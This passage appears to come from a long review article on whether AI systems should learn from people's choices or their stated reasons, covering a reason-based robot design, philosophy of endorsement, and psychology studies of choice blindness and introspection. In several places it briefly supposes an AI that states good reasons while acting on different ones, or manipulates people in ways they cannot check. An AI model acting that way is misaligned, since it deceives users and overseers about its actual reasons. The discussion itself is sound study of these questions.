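| Neither | Rejected, because it ignores triggered rules | Rejected, because it ignores the rescue rule |

If rescue ranks higher, the robot has only one acceptable option. Without a ranking it has two, and it picks between them at random.

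Suppose a robot has learned both rules but no ranking, and it happens to choose waiting. It stays where it is instead of moving onto the bridge, and the person drowns. The judge then tells it that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. If the robot had no rule linking drowning to rescue, it would add one. It already has this rule, so it only needs to rank it above the rules it just followed, in this case the waiting rule. The next time it faces the same conflict, it will go to the rescue.

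The judge has to give the reason because two morally relevant facts were present: there was a person in the water and a person on the bridge. If the judge had said only "you should have rescued someone", the robot couldn't have told which fact was the reason. If it had linked rescue to the person on the bridge, it might later have tried to rescue somebody who was safe.

This design also makes the robot's explanations unusually reliable, because the rule it would cite to justify waiting is the same rule that blocked it from moving. With a language model, a developer has to investigate whether a stated reason influenced the model's behavior.

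Somebody still has to tell the robot which facts might matter and which movements count as waiting or rescuing. In the expense case, a judge could say, "You should have suggested talking to the colleague, because the error may be innocent." The resulting rule would still apply if everybody in the office disliked the colleague. But the chatbot would first have to recognise from the user's message that the error might be innocent, and much of the difficulty of giving good advice is noticing such facts.

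### From the design to a working agent

Baum and colleagues presented the design without experiments. Dargasz (2025) built the first working version in a master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. This version uses separate components for different duties. A trained neural network carries out rescues, for example, while a safety filter can block moves that would push people off the bridge. In early tests in simulated bridge worlds, the agent learned reasons from corrections and acted on the duties that followed from those reasons.

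A program with fixed rules acted as the judge in these tests. Baum and colleagues had suggested this for early versions because it guarantees consistent feedback, which people might not provide. If one person ranked rescue above waiting and another did the reverse, no single ranking could satisfy both. The thesis shows that the agent can learn from clear and consistent corrections, but it does not yet show that people can supply them.

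A robot can also learn more from a correction than the judge intended. Once it ranks rescue above waiting, it may push a bystander into the water on its way to save somebody else. Dargasz considers this reasoning arguably sound. But a judge who said only "because the person was drowning" may never have thought about the bystander, and might have wanted the robot to wait a few seconds for the bridge to clear.

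Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, raise a more general objection to fixed rankings. They discuss a familiar example in which keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner would mean letting a child drown. The child's life clearly matters more, but most philosophers think the relative importance of two considerations can change with the situation, so a child's welfare might matter less than a promise in another case. They are criticizing a system that ranks several rewards in a fixed order, but the objection also applies to the delivery robot. If somebody in the water were close to the shore and in little danger, waiting might be the better choice.

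They also explain why a single reward number is a poor substitute for reasons. There are often several reasons for and against the same act, and they can be of different kinds, but a reward keeps only their sum. In the dinner example, saving the child is right, but the promise still counts, so the person owes the friend an apology. A total that favours the rescue has no record of the promise. The delivery robot does better because the waiting rule remains in its memory even when the rescue rule defeats it.

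Knoks and Slavkovik also distinguish a right act from a fitting response, which must rest on considerations that support it. Donating to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying is a fitting response, but making the same donation to look good isn't, even though it helps just as much. The popularity reply in the expense case has the same fault, since it recommends the right conversation for a reason that has little to do with what the user owes the colleague.

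### Whether people want AI to reason as they do

Even if collecting reasons didn't make an AI system more accurate, people might still prefer one that reasoned as they do. In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that this matters most when a system makes important decisions on somebody's behalf. A hospital administrator may be unwilling to let a system allocate kidneys by a method that feels foreign, even if it usually picks the patients the administrator would.

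Researchers surveyed 150 people in the United States about three imaginary kinds of AI. One couldn't explain how it reached its decisions. The other two explained themselves accurately, but one's reasoning could feel unfamiliar, while the other reasoned as "a thoughtful, informed person" would. The researchers told participants to assume all three were equally accurate, so that a preference for human-like reasoning couldn't simply reflect a belief that it gets better results.

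Significant majorities preferred human-like reasoning in 5 of 16 areas, including advice on moral dilemmas, decisions about scarce medical treatment, eligibility for bail and the choice of military targets. People leaned towards the AI with unfamiliar reasoning for software troubleshooting, investment risk analysis and fraud detection. They leaned towards the one that couldn't explain itself for scheduling meetings and predicting the weather, though many had no preference.

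People therefore seem to want human-like reasoning mainly when a decision involves values or somebody's life. This fits the distinction between tasks with and without a reliable answer key. People can soon check a weather forecast against the weather, but nobody can look up the correct answer to a moral dilemma, so anyone judging the advice has to look at the reasons.

Keswani and colleagues also asked people to rank systems for allocating kidneys and for controlling a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident. The favourite had human-like reasoning, was easy to understand and let the user modify it. The same system without the option to modify it came second, ahead of one that was easy to understand and modifiable but had unfamiliar reasoning. On the whole, people cared more about starting from reasoning like their own than about being able to change it.

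The survey's wording may have encouraged these answers. Most people would probably like the sound of a "thoughtful, informed person", while the alternative's reasoning was described as something that could feel "foreign". Preferring an AI that reasons like a thoughtful, informed person also isn't quite the same as wanting one that reasons like the user.

Other answers suggest that people cared more about explanations than about whether an AI decided as they would. The researchers asked how strongly various qualities would affect trust, on a scale from 0 to 5, when stakes were low and when they were high. A clear explanation mattered 0.80 points more when the stakes were high. Deciding as the user would mattered 0.37 points more, the smallest increase of the five qualities tested. Some of the demand for human-like reasoning may be a demand for reasoning that people can follow and check.

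Building a system that reasons like a particular person would be difficult from choices alone. Keswani and colleagues note that researchers often assume people add up the factors in a decision, giving each a fixed weight. But in interviews about kidney allocation, many people described rules with thresholds. Someone might ignore a patient's age up to 70 and count it heavily after that. A model with fixed weights could predict most of this person's choices but would wrongly treat a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old differently. Asking the person about age could reveal the threshold immediately, while inferring it from choices would require enough cases with patients on either side of it.

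What people say may also conflict with what they choose. Keswani and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who claims to value varied educational backgrounds but keeps choosing candidates from elite universities. A system trained on the choices would copy the habit, while a system trained on the stated reason would make decisions the manager has never made. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing the manager the conflict and asking whether to change the model or the decisions. The manager might decide that the habit was a bias, or realise that elite degrees had mattered to them all along.

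## What it means to endorse a choice and to respond to reasons

A developer who has watched the hiring manager's choices and heard the manager's stated values still doesn't know which of the two the manager endorses. Philosophers disagree about how to settle this. Some look at what people choose, and others at which of their own desires people approve of, what they would want if they knew more, or what they would conclude after comparing their principles with their judgements of particular cases. Reasons matter in most of these accounts. This seems to favour training AI systems on reasons, although the best evidence for training a system can differ from what the developer wants it to achieve.

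### Accounts of endorsement

Economists often infer what people prefer from what they choose, which is called revealed preference. If the user could have reported the colleague but spoke to them privately instead, an economist would infer that the user preferred the private conversation. The approach suits developers because they can observe choices, and because people may describe their behavior too flatteringly. But choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons* (Safaei, 2024) discusses a man called Bernard who orders a gin and tonic and receives a glass of petrol that he can't tell apart from one. If he drinks it, that doesn't show he prefers petrol to gin, because he believes he is drinking gin.

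A developer can try to estimate people's beliefs and mistakes along with their preferences. But Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that any behaviour also fits a person who wants the opposite of what they seem to want and always chooses wrongly. Neither the person's choices nor a general rule to prefer simpler explanations rules this out, even though nobody would believe it.

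Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people also have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug but also want not to act on that craving. If they take the drug anyway, they have chosen it without endorsing it. Similarly, the user who was glad of the conversation but ashamed of the motive endorses what they did but disowns the wish to be popular that led to it.

Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should have more authority than the craving it opposes. Appealing to a third desire in favor of the second raises the same question again. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by committing to a desire wholeheartedly. That answer is weakest when somebody else has produced the commitment. For example, a chatbot that made its users crave popularity could also make them endorse the craving.

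In 1986, Peter Railton put more weight on information. He proposed that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want them to want. In his example, a traveller who feels ill craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. His informed self would want him to want clear fluids instead. The informed self is an adviser rather than a model to copy. In the expense case, for example, someone who already knew that the colleague had mistyped a figure would not need to ask about it, but would still want their less informed self to ask.

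Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that no single adviser could take in all the information this requires. To know what a life is like, you have to appreciate it as the person living it would, and the traits that let someone appreciate one life may prevent them from appreciating another. An adviser who had absorbed every possible life might also have changed so much that the original person had little reason to defer to them. The objection is stronger for a choice of career or religion than for the expense claim, where the user lacks only a few ordinary facts.

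Information also doesn't help with every change of mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who practises an art form to come to appreciate it. The later preference isn't better informed than the earlier one in any simple sense, so an adviser defined by information has no obvious way to choose between the two. The same problem arises, more worryingly, when people adapt their preferences to oppressive conditions.

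John Rawls described a method of reflection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that needs no perfect adviser. As Carlsmith (2026) explains in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, people move back and forth between their intuitions about cases and their general principles, and revise either when they conflict. They hope to reach a reflective equilibrium, where the two fit together. Suppose the user thinks that a well-liked colleague should get a quiet word and a disliked one should be reported. The principle that people deserve a hearing supports the first judgement and conflicts with the second. The user could give up the second judgement, or look for a relevant difference between the colleagues and fail to find one.

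A set of beliefs can fit together and still be wrong. In another essay, Carlsmith considers a policy of simply trusting one's intuitions in each case, and observes that slaveholders could have defended themselves the same way. They could also have found principles that fit their intuitions. Later versions of Rawls's method require people to consider rival theories and the arguments for them, which makes a comfortable prejudice harder to keep but doesn't guarantee that people will give it up. Two careful people who start from different judgements may also reach different conclusions.

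Reflective endorsement here means approval that survives informed consideration of one's reasons. The idea draws on Frankfurt, Railton and Rawls and shares the problems of their accounts, so any practical measure of it will be an approximation.

### Reasons that justify and reasons that move people

The petrol in Bernard's glass is a normative reason not to drink from it, because it counts against drinking whether or not he knows the petrol is there. His motivating reason, the consideration he acts on, is that he wants a gin and tonic and thinks he has one. The two kinds of reason can also differ when somebody knows all the facts. The colleague's possible innocence is a normative reason for the quiet word, but the user's motivating reason may be a wish to be popular.

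Safaei argues that a person can be motivated by a consideration that is a normative reason and still not be responding to that reason. The argument uses Kant's example of a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because a good reputation brings in customers. In Safaei's version, the shopkeeper pays close attention to what is fair, so fairness affects his prices, but he cares about it only as a way of making money. A chatbot that had learned to weigh the colleague's side because graders reward it would resemble the shopkeeper, even if all its advice was sound.

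Good motives aren't enough either. In an example Safaei takes from the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, Jean drives a friend to an important meeting to spare her the embarrassment of arriving late. That is the right thing to do, but Jean might have done it even if she'd had a much stronger reason to be elsewhere, so she may have got it right by luck. Safaei therefore favours the view that responding to a reason means showing competence in using it, much as a good cook shows competence in using salt.

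This kind of competence doesn't require someone to state the reason, or even to believe they have it. Young children can respond to another child's distress before they have any concept of a reason. If Safaei is right, a person who chooses well but explains the choice badly may still be responding to the right reasons, and a developer who discarded the choice because of the explanation would lose good evidence.

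### Whether reasons rest on desires

T. M. Scanlon and Joseph Raz argue that desires are usually based on reasons. Someone who wants to talk to the colleague normally sees something in favour of it, such as the chance to clear up a mistake, and loses the desire on learning that the colleague has already corrected the claim. Warren Quinn imagined a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees, although he has no wish to hear music or news. The urge alone does not seem to give him any reason to turn one on.

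Followers of David Hume hold instead that reasons rest on desires. According to *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2012), Hume thought that even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger wasn't contrary to reason, unless it involved a false belief. In a more recent defence, Mark Schroeder imagines a party where there will be dancing. That is a reason to go for Ronnie, who loves dancing, but not for Bradley, who can't stand it. The obvious explanation is that they want different things. Schroeder adds that Ronnie can decide by thinking about the dancing, without thinking about his own desires.

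Both sides can accept that people want most of what they ask of a chatbot for some further reason. Someone who wants a shorter email usually has a purpose in mind, and would want a longer one if that served the purpose better. The two sides disagree about a user who knows all the facts, has thought carefully and still cares only about popularity. If Scanlon and Raz are right, that user may be overlooking a reason to be fair. On the Humean view, the user may have no such reason, and a chatbot that urged fairness on them would be promoting somebody else's values.

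### Varying the reason and watching the act

In their book on moral responsibility, *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza divide responsiveness to reasons into receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on them. One can test for both by changing the reasons, keeping the agent's way of deciding the same, and seeing whether the act changes.

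In the expense case, a tester could change how the office feels about the colleague, or add messages showing that the colleague inflated the claim on purpose.

| What the tester changes | Advice guided by fairness | Advice guided by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Quiet word | Quiet word |
| The office dislikes the colleague | Quiet word | Report |
| Messages show that the error was deliberate | Report | Quiet word |
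| Both | Report | Report |

Only the two middle rows show which reason guides the advice. If the tester changed both facts at once, the two chatbots would agree again. The test can also distinguish receptivity from reactivity. If a chatbot remarked on the incriminating messages but still recommended a quiet word, without giving any other reason, it would have recognised the new reason but failed to act on it.

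How responsive to reasons an agent must be depends on the purpose. *Against Coercion* (2026) applies a weak standard, under which an agent qualifies if there is even one alternative situation in which it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and would act on it. According to the paper, current language models arguably show some responsiveness already. But a chatbot could meet the weak standard even if it would change its advice only when a colleague threatened to burn down the office. Fischer and Ravizza themselves set a stricter standard, under which the reasons an agent recognises must form an understandable pattern and include some moral reasons.

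Fischer and Ravizza set a weaker requirement for reactivity, because they thought that an agent who can act on one sufficient reason can act on any. Alfred Mele replied with the case of a man whose fear of open spaces keeps him from attending his daughter's wedding next door, although he would run outside if his house were on fire. Running from a fire hardly shows that he could have gone to the wedding. Even Fischer and Ravizza's full standard is too low for a developer, because it was designed for holding agents responsible, and users need a chatbot to respond to the right reasons most of the time.

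Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that reasons guide language models. Keshet argues that learned probabilities fully describe how a model turns inputs into outputs, and that a model can't own its outputs as commitments. This is a serious objection to holding models responsible, but it matters less for predicting their advice. If a chatbot's recommendations reliably follow the evidence of innocence and ignore office gossip, a user benefits whether or not that pattern counts as guidance in Keshet's sense.

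### How a change of reason reverses a preference

Dietrich and List turned the idea that preferences depend on reasons into a formal theory. Options have properties, and a person's motivational state, M, is the set of properties that matter to them at the time. The person also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. They prefer option x to option y when

{properties in M that x has} ranks above {properties in M that y has}

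In their example, someone choosing a cake ranks sweet and healthy together first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. Suppose the bakery has two cakes, one sweet but unhealthy and the other healthy but not sweet. The person prefers the sweet cake when only sweetness matters to them, but prefers the healthy one once health matters too. Their preference reverses even though the cakes and the weighing relation stay the same.

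The same method works for the expense claim, where having a quiet word with the colleague is always the fair option, but reporting them becomes the popular option if the office dislikes them. The table is based on the assumption that the user prefers an option with either property to one with neither.

| What matters to the user | Office likes the colleague | Office dislikes the colleague |
|---|---|---|
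| Fairness only | Quiet word | Quiet word |
| Popularity only | Quiet word | Report |
| Both, with fairness ranked higher | Quiet word | Quiet word |
| Both, with popularity ranked higher | Quiet word | Report |

The choice in the original case shows nothing about what matters to the user. The choice in the second case helps, but it still doesn't show whether the user ignores popularity or cares about it a little. Similarly, a written reason such as "because it's fair" can name a property that matters to the user without showing how it ranks against others.

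In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) prove that a person's preferences fit the theory exactly when they follow two rules. The proof assumes that if two sets of reasons could each motivate the person, the reasons common to both could also motivate the person on their own.

1. If the same motivating reasons apply to two options, the person is indifferent between them.
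2. If a new reason starts to matter but applies to neither option, the person's preference between them stays the same.

The second rule has an apparent counterexample. A diner prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. The diner then starts to care about having Bordeaux with dinner and switches to preferring the organic restaurant, although neither place serves wine. Dietrich and List reply that the diner must also have started to care about sophisticated food, which the organic restaurant does offer.

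That reply is plausible, but a theory that can always add another hidden reason risks fitting any choice a person makes. Dietrich and List accept that the theory can't be tested without further assumptions, though modest ones are enough. For example, if at most three properties can matter to a person at once, there are only eight possible combinations of them, so the person can't sort options into more than eight levels of preference.

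Consistent choices also don't guarantee a consistent weighing of reasons. Dietrich and List imagine three cars, each with exactly two of the properties fast, big and environmentally friendly. A buyer's preferences among the three can be perfectly consistent in every motivational state even if they rank fast above big, big above environmentally friendly, and environmentally friendly above fast. More choices among these cars would never reveal the cycle, but it couldn't persist if the market also offered cars with only one of the properties, or none, because the buyer would then have to rank the properties directly.

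The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz compares Dietrich and List's theory with multi-attribute utility theory, a standard method that also describes options by their properties. Their version is distinctive because the properties that matter can change while the weighing relation stays fixed.

An economist might try to avoid this by describing outcomes in more detail. A quiet word in a friendly office and a quiet word in a hostile one would then be different outcomes. The user's preferences among such outcomes might never change, and new information would only change which outcome they expected. Dietrich and List argue that this works for some changes of preference but not all. The approach requires people to have assigned some probability in advance to every relevant outcome, including ones that had never occurred to them. It also can't account for someone fighting an alcohol addiction who avoids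 a bar because they know their preferences will be different inside. If the user has never thought about the colleague's side, they need somebody to point it out.

### From preferences to standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply a similar view of preferences to AI. They criticise what they call preferentism, a set of ideas which holds that people and rational agents act to satisfy their preferences, and that AI systems should satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many.

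Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from the familiar problem that a preference doesn't include the reasons behind it, so it is a poor guide to what the person would endorse when new options appear. They suggest that people make many decisions by evaluating the options using concepts such as honesty or helpfulness, trading these values off where they can, and then choosing. Sometimes people can't make the trade-off. For example, someone who must choose between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom may find neither option better without finding them equally good, which a single reward number can't represent.

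Preferences also change over time and depend on other people, so a developer who aims to satisfy them has to decide which ones count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A good assistant, for example, would help someone think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and might refuse to help harm a third party. They still think a reward model can work well for tasks like planning a trip or buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade one value off against another.

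A person's role matters too. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the view that roles give people reasons they would otherwise lack. If the user with the expense claim is the company's auditor, they may have a duty to record the error even if they also talk to the colleague. An assistant that knew only that most people prefer to raise such errors privately would miss this.

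Two criticisms of related proposals also apply to this one. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects to Gabriel and Keeling's suggestion that AI should follow principles chosen by a fair process, because developers would then have to define a fair process instead of the right values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise need to explain who takes part in the negotiation and what counts as agreement. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) warns that social norms can be harmful or exclude people.

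Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that many norms are oppressive, so they don't simply defer to prevailing norms. But if the standard is what people would agree to under better conditions, it faces some of the same difficulties as Railton's adviser, since somebody still has to work out what people would say in a discussion that never took place.

### Extending human concepts to new cases

No agreed standard will cover every situation an AI system encounters. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the 2026 essay in a personal capacity, argues that philosophy is largely how people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases, and that AI systems will have to do a lot of this. One of the essay's examples is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no objectively correct way to extend existing moral practice to that question, but people may still care how an AI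 system does it and want it to reason in a way they would recognise as their own.

Carlsmith distinguishes the ability to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection from the disposition to do it. Sufficiently advanced systems will probably gain the ability without special effort, so the disposition is the greater worry. It may be unusually hard to train because events don't show whether a philosophical conclusion is right. People can eventually check a forecast against what happened, but they have no similar check on their conclusion about the pigs, which could be wrong even if everybody agreed on it.

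The essay's most pressing example is manipulation. A highly capable system may find ways to influence people that no existing rule describes and that people can't fully understand. It would need to extend the concept of manipulation to these new cases as people would want, even though they couldn't check its work. But Carlsmith doesn't think AI systems need perfect philosophy to be safe. They can often ask people about difficult cases, and they don't need subtle arguments to see that killing people or lying about one's motives is wrong. A reader commenting on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* was less reassured, arguing that if AI systems surpass people at most things while still being bad at philosophy, it may be too late to pause.

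Judging outcomes helps little in such cases, and judging reasons solves only part of the problem. A person can follow an argument about pigs and say where it goes wrong, but may not be able to do this with an argument about a form of influence they don't understand.

### Targets and training signals

Even if people endorse choices because of the reasons behind them, it doesn't follow that an AI system has to be trained on reasons to learn what people endorse. The target, which is what the developer wants the system to achieve, can differ from the training signal, which is the evidence used to adjust the system. A doctor whose target is a patient's health may adjust the treatment according to blood tests, because the tests are quick and reliable enough.

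Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar distinction. They warn against confusing a rule for combining people's preferences with the standard the rule is meant to serve, and treat preferences as information about that standard. They also suggest that existing training on human comparisons already works this way, because people who compare answers are usually judging how well each one meets a standard such as truthfulness. A developer could therefore accept their argument about the target and keep collecting choices. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that the signal is normally fixed when developers collect the data, so it won't keep up if people's standards change.

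A training signal can teach more than it directly measures. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only on final answers, and it also learned to judge reasoning steps. But a system rewarded for stating good reasons may learn only to state them and, like the shopkeeper, act on different ones.

Whether choices or reasons are the better signal depends on how much effort each takes to collect, how often it is wrong and which cases it covers. Suppose a developer wants to know whether someone cares more about fairness or popularity. Writing a reason takes the person 55 seconds and identifies the right answer 90% of the time. Making a choice takes five seconds and, when fairness and popularity favour different advice, identifies the right answer 80% of the time. The person can make 11 such choices in the time it takes to write one reason. If the errors are independent, the answer that most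 of the 11 choices point to will be right about 99% of the time.

In the original expense case, though, fairness and popularity lead to the same advice. Eleven choices, or even 11,000, would leave the developer guessing between them, while one written reason would still be right 90% of the time. The choices would also lose much of their advantage if the person kept making the same kind of mistake, such as always picking the shorter reply.

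Because endorsement depends on reasons, the case for testing how a system responds to reasons is therefore stronger than the case for training it on them. Whatever training signal they use, developers need to test the finished system on cases where good and bad reasons lead to different advice. Whether written reasons are worth collecting for training depends largely on that assumed figure of 90%, which would be far too high if people often misidentify their own reasons.

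## Whether people know their own reasons

When psychologists ask people why they made a choice, the answers range from almost perfectly accurate to confident explanations of choices that the people never made. People are most accurate when the influence on their choice was obvious and seems sensible to care about, and least accurate when something trivial or embarrassing decided it. The assumption that a written reason is right 90% of the time may therefore be reasonable for some questions and far too optimistic for others. Choices can be unreliable too, because people may reverse them when the order or wording of a question changes.

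### Influences that people don't report

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case against trusting stated reasons. In one study, the researchers asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, almost everybody said no. Position also influenced choices in a study where 378 people chose among four different nightgowns.

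In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. The word pairs raised the share of related answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs, but they said they had chosen Tide because it was the best-known brand or because their mothers used it.

People also said they were influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. When 152 students read an extract from a novel about a baby's death, some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the story's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted that it would have increased the impact for them too.

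Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who give a reason for a choice are usually working out what would normally cause such a choice, much as an outsider would, rather than observing their own thinking. Their answer is right if the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. For example, few people would think they liked a pair of stockings because it was at the right-hand end of a table.

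These studies can't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected mistakes. Position is also an odd thing to expect in an explanation, because it can cause a choice but nobody would consider it a reason to prefer one pair of stockings.

A developer can correct for the effect of position on people's choices by showing the answers in random order. If people chose among identical stockings this way, their choices would correctly show no overall preference, but their written reasons would still describe differences in quality that didn't exist.

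### Explaining a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to get people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed. The researchers called this failure "choice blindness".

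Explanations for the swapped faces were as detailed and confident as those for real choices. Some mentioned features that only the swapped face had, which can't have been reasons for the original choice. Others described the face the person had actually picked. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also invent many of their explanations for real choices. The similarity doesn't prove this, since true and invented explanations could easily sound alike.

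People can also fail to notice when their stated moral opinions are reversed. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with moral statements on a nine-point scale. A hidden paper slip then reversed two of the statements. For example, someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. When the researchers asked people to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

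People corrected a changed statement more often when they had stronger views on it, but even those who had given the most extreme ratings failed to correct about a third of the changes. People who said they generally held strong moral opinions were no better at catching the changes than anyone else.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with the comparisons that developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people each chose the better of two replies in 20 rounds. In four rounds, the next page showed the rejected reply as their choice and asked them to justify it. People failed to point out 91% of the 200 swaps. One person had chosen a reply that explained how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. The next page instead showed a reply claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

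However, people who don't report a swap may still have noticed it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer experiments with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. With colour photographs, people reported 56% of the swaps at the time. After learning about the trick, they correctly identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported. With black-and-white faces, which were closer to the original experiment, that figure was only 29%. In both experiments, people's pupils widened even for swaps they hadn't reported.

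Many of those who hadn't reported the swaps said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Some may have realised what had happened only when the researchers explained it, and Grassi and colleagues accept that memory and hindsight could have affected the answers. But their results make it hard to treat every unreported swap as evidence that people don't know what they chose.

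Whether people noticed the swaps matters less to a developer. Eight of the ten people who reported no swaps in the photograph experiment said they had made up reasons for images they knew they hadn't chosen. Someone who does this while comparing chatbot replies gives the developer a false reason, even if they know their own reasons. In Wu's experiment, the original choice still accurately recorded what the person had picked, and only the explanation was attached to the wrong reply.

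The simplest precaution is to keep both replies on screen, with the chosen one marked, while the person explains. That would prevent mix-ups like those in the experiments, though it wouldn't help someone who never knew why they preferred the reply.

### Moral judgements without reasons

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral judgements mostly come from quick intuitions, and that people then look for reasons to support them. In 2000, Haidt and two colleagues described interviewing about 30 students about several stories, including one in which an adult brother and sister have sex once. In the story, they both consent, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most students called it wrong, and the interviewer challenged each reason they gave. Many eventually admitted that they couldn't explain their judgement but refused to change it. Haidt and colleagues called this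 moral dumbfounding.

Edward Royzman and colleagues replied in 2015 that the students may have had good reasons. In their experiments, people often doubted that the siblings would escape harm. Others thought incest was wrong in itself, which is a reason even if it can't be broken down further. Once the researchers took these beliefs into account, almost nobody condemned the siblings without a reason.

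In 2020, Cillian McHugh and colleagues questioned that conclusion, because people may agree with a reason a researcher suggests even if they didn't base their judgement on it. They looked for people who mentioned the risk of harm without prompting, agreed that it was a reason, and applied it consistently to other cases. Few people met all three conditions.

This test is useful for much more than studying reactions to incest stories. If people choose their reasons from a fixed list, as they did when judging the simulated robot's routes, a developer learns only which reasons they are willing to accept. A stronger test would be to ask people for their reasons first and then check whether they apply them to a new case, such as an expense claim by a colleague they dislike.

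### When thinking about reasons changes the choice

Asking people for their reasons can also change their preferences. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts', compared with 0.55 for students who just tasted and rated the jams. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none.

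Wilson and Schooler argued that people focus on qualities that are easy to describe, such as how lumpy a jam is, and then adjust their opinion to fit what they have written. One objection is that students need not like what the experts like.

A 1993 study by Wilson and other colleagues avoids that objection by measuring people's own later satisfaction. Students chose a poster to take home, either a reproduction of a painting or a humorous picture. Compared with the other students, those who first analysed their reasons chose the humorous posters more often and were less satisfied with their choice three weeks later. The researchers suggest that it is easier to explain why a poster is funny than why a Monet is beautiful, and that people's original feelings gradually return.

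Chatbot replies also have qualities that are hard to describe, such as warmth or good judgement. If a developer asks for reasons before each choice, people may start to favour replies with numbered steps or more facts, because these are easy to point to. These studies suggest that a few minutes of reflection can move people further from what they would endorse, even though it is meant to bring them closer. Knowing the subject seems to reduce this effect. In earlier work, Wilson and colleagues found that explaining an attitude disrupted it mainly in people who knew little about the subject.

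### Evidence that people know what they weigh

The best recent evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues' *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). They criticise earlier research for testing small groups of students and for assuming that everybody chooses using a weighted sum, which multiplies the value of each of an option's qualities by a fixed weight and adds the results.

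The researchers had people make 100 choices, either between homes or between films. The options differed in nine qualities, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. People then reported how much weight they had given each quality. The researchers compared these reports with each person's actual weights, which they worked out by finding the decision method that best fitted the person's choices.

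The average correlation between the two was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44. Accuracy for homes was high partly because some people had decided by a single quality and only had to name it. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82.

Morris and colleagues tested whether people were just inferring their reasons from their choices. They showed each person's choices to an observer, who was paid for accurate guesses. The observers did worse than the people themselves, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. People therefore seem to know something about their own decisions that an outsider can't work out from the choices. This advantage is hard to explain with Nisbett and Wilson's theory.

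Differences between the studies help reconcile their results. Morris and colleagues listed every quality on the screen, told people in advance to pay attention to how they were choosing, and studied considerations that anyone might sensibly mention, whereas Nisbett and Wilson studied influences that people had no reason to suspect. Someone comparing chatbot replies may accurately report that they wanted more detail without realising that they also favoured the reply on the right because of its position.

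People were less accurate about how they had combined the qualities. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their overall method, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. According to the models that Morris and colleagues fitted, 40% of people had used the weighted sum that earlier researchers assumed, and the rest had taken shortcuts, such as deciding by the most important quality alone.

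Interviews about kidney transplants showed similar variety. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the US public which of two patients should receive a kidney and why. Ten used thresholds, like the age cut-off described earlier, or other rules that a weighted sum can't represent. Some ignored less important facts to simplify the decision, or gave each patient points for favourable facts.

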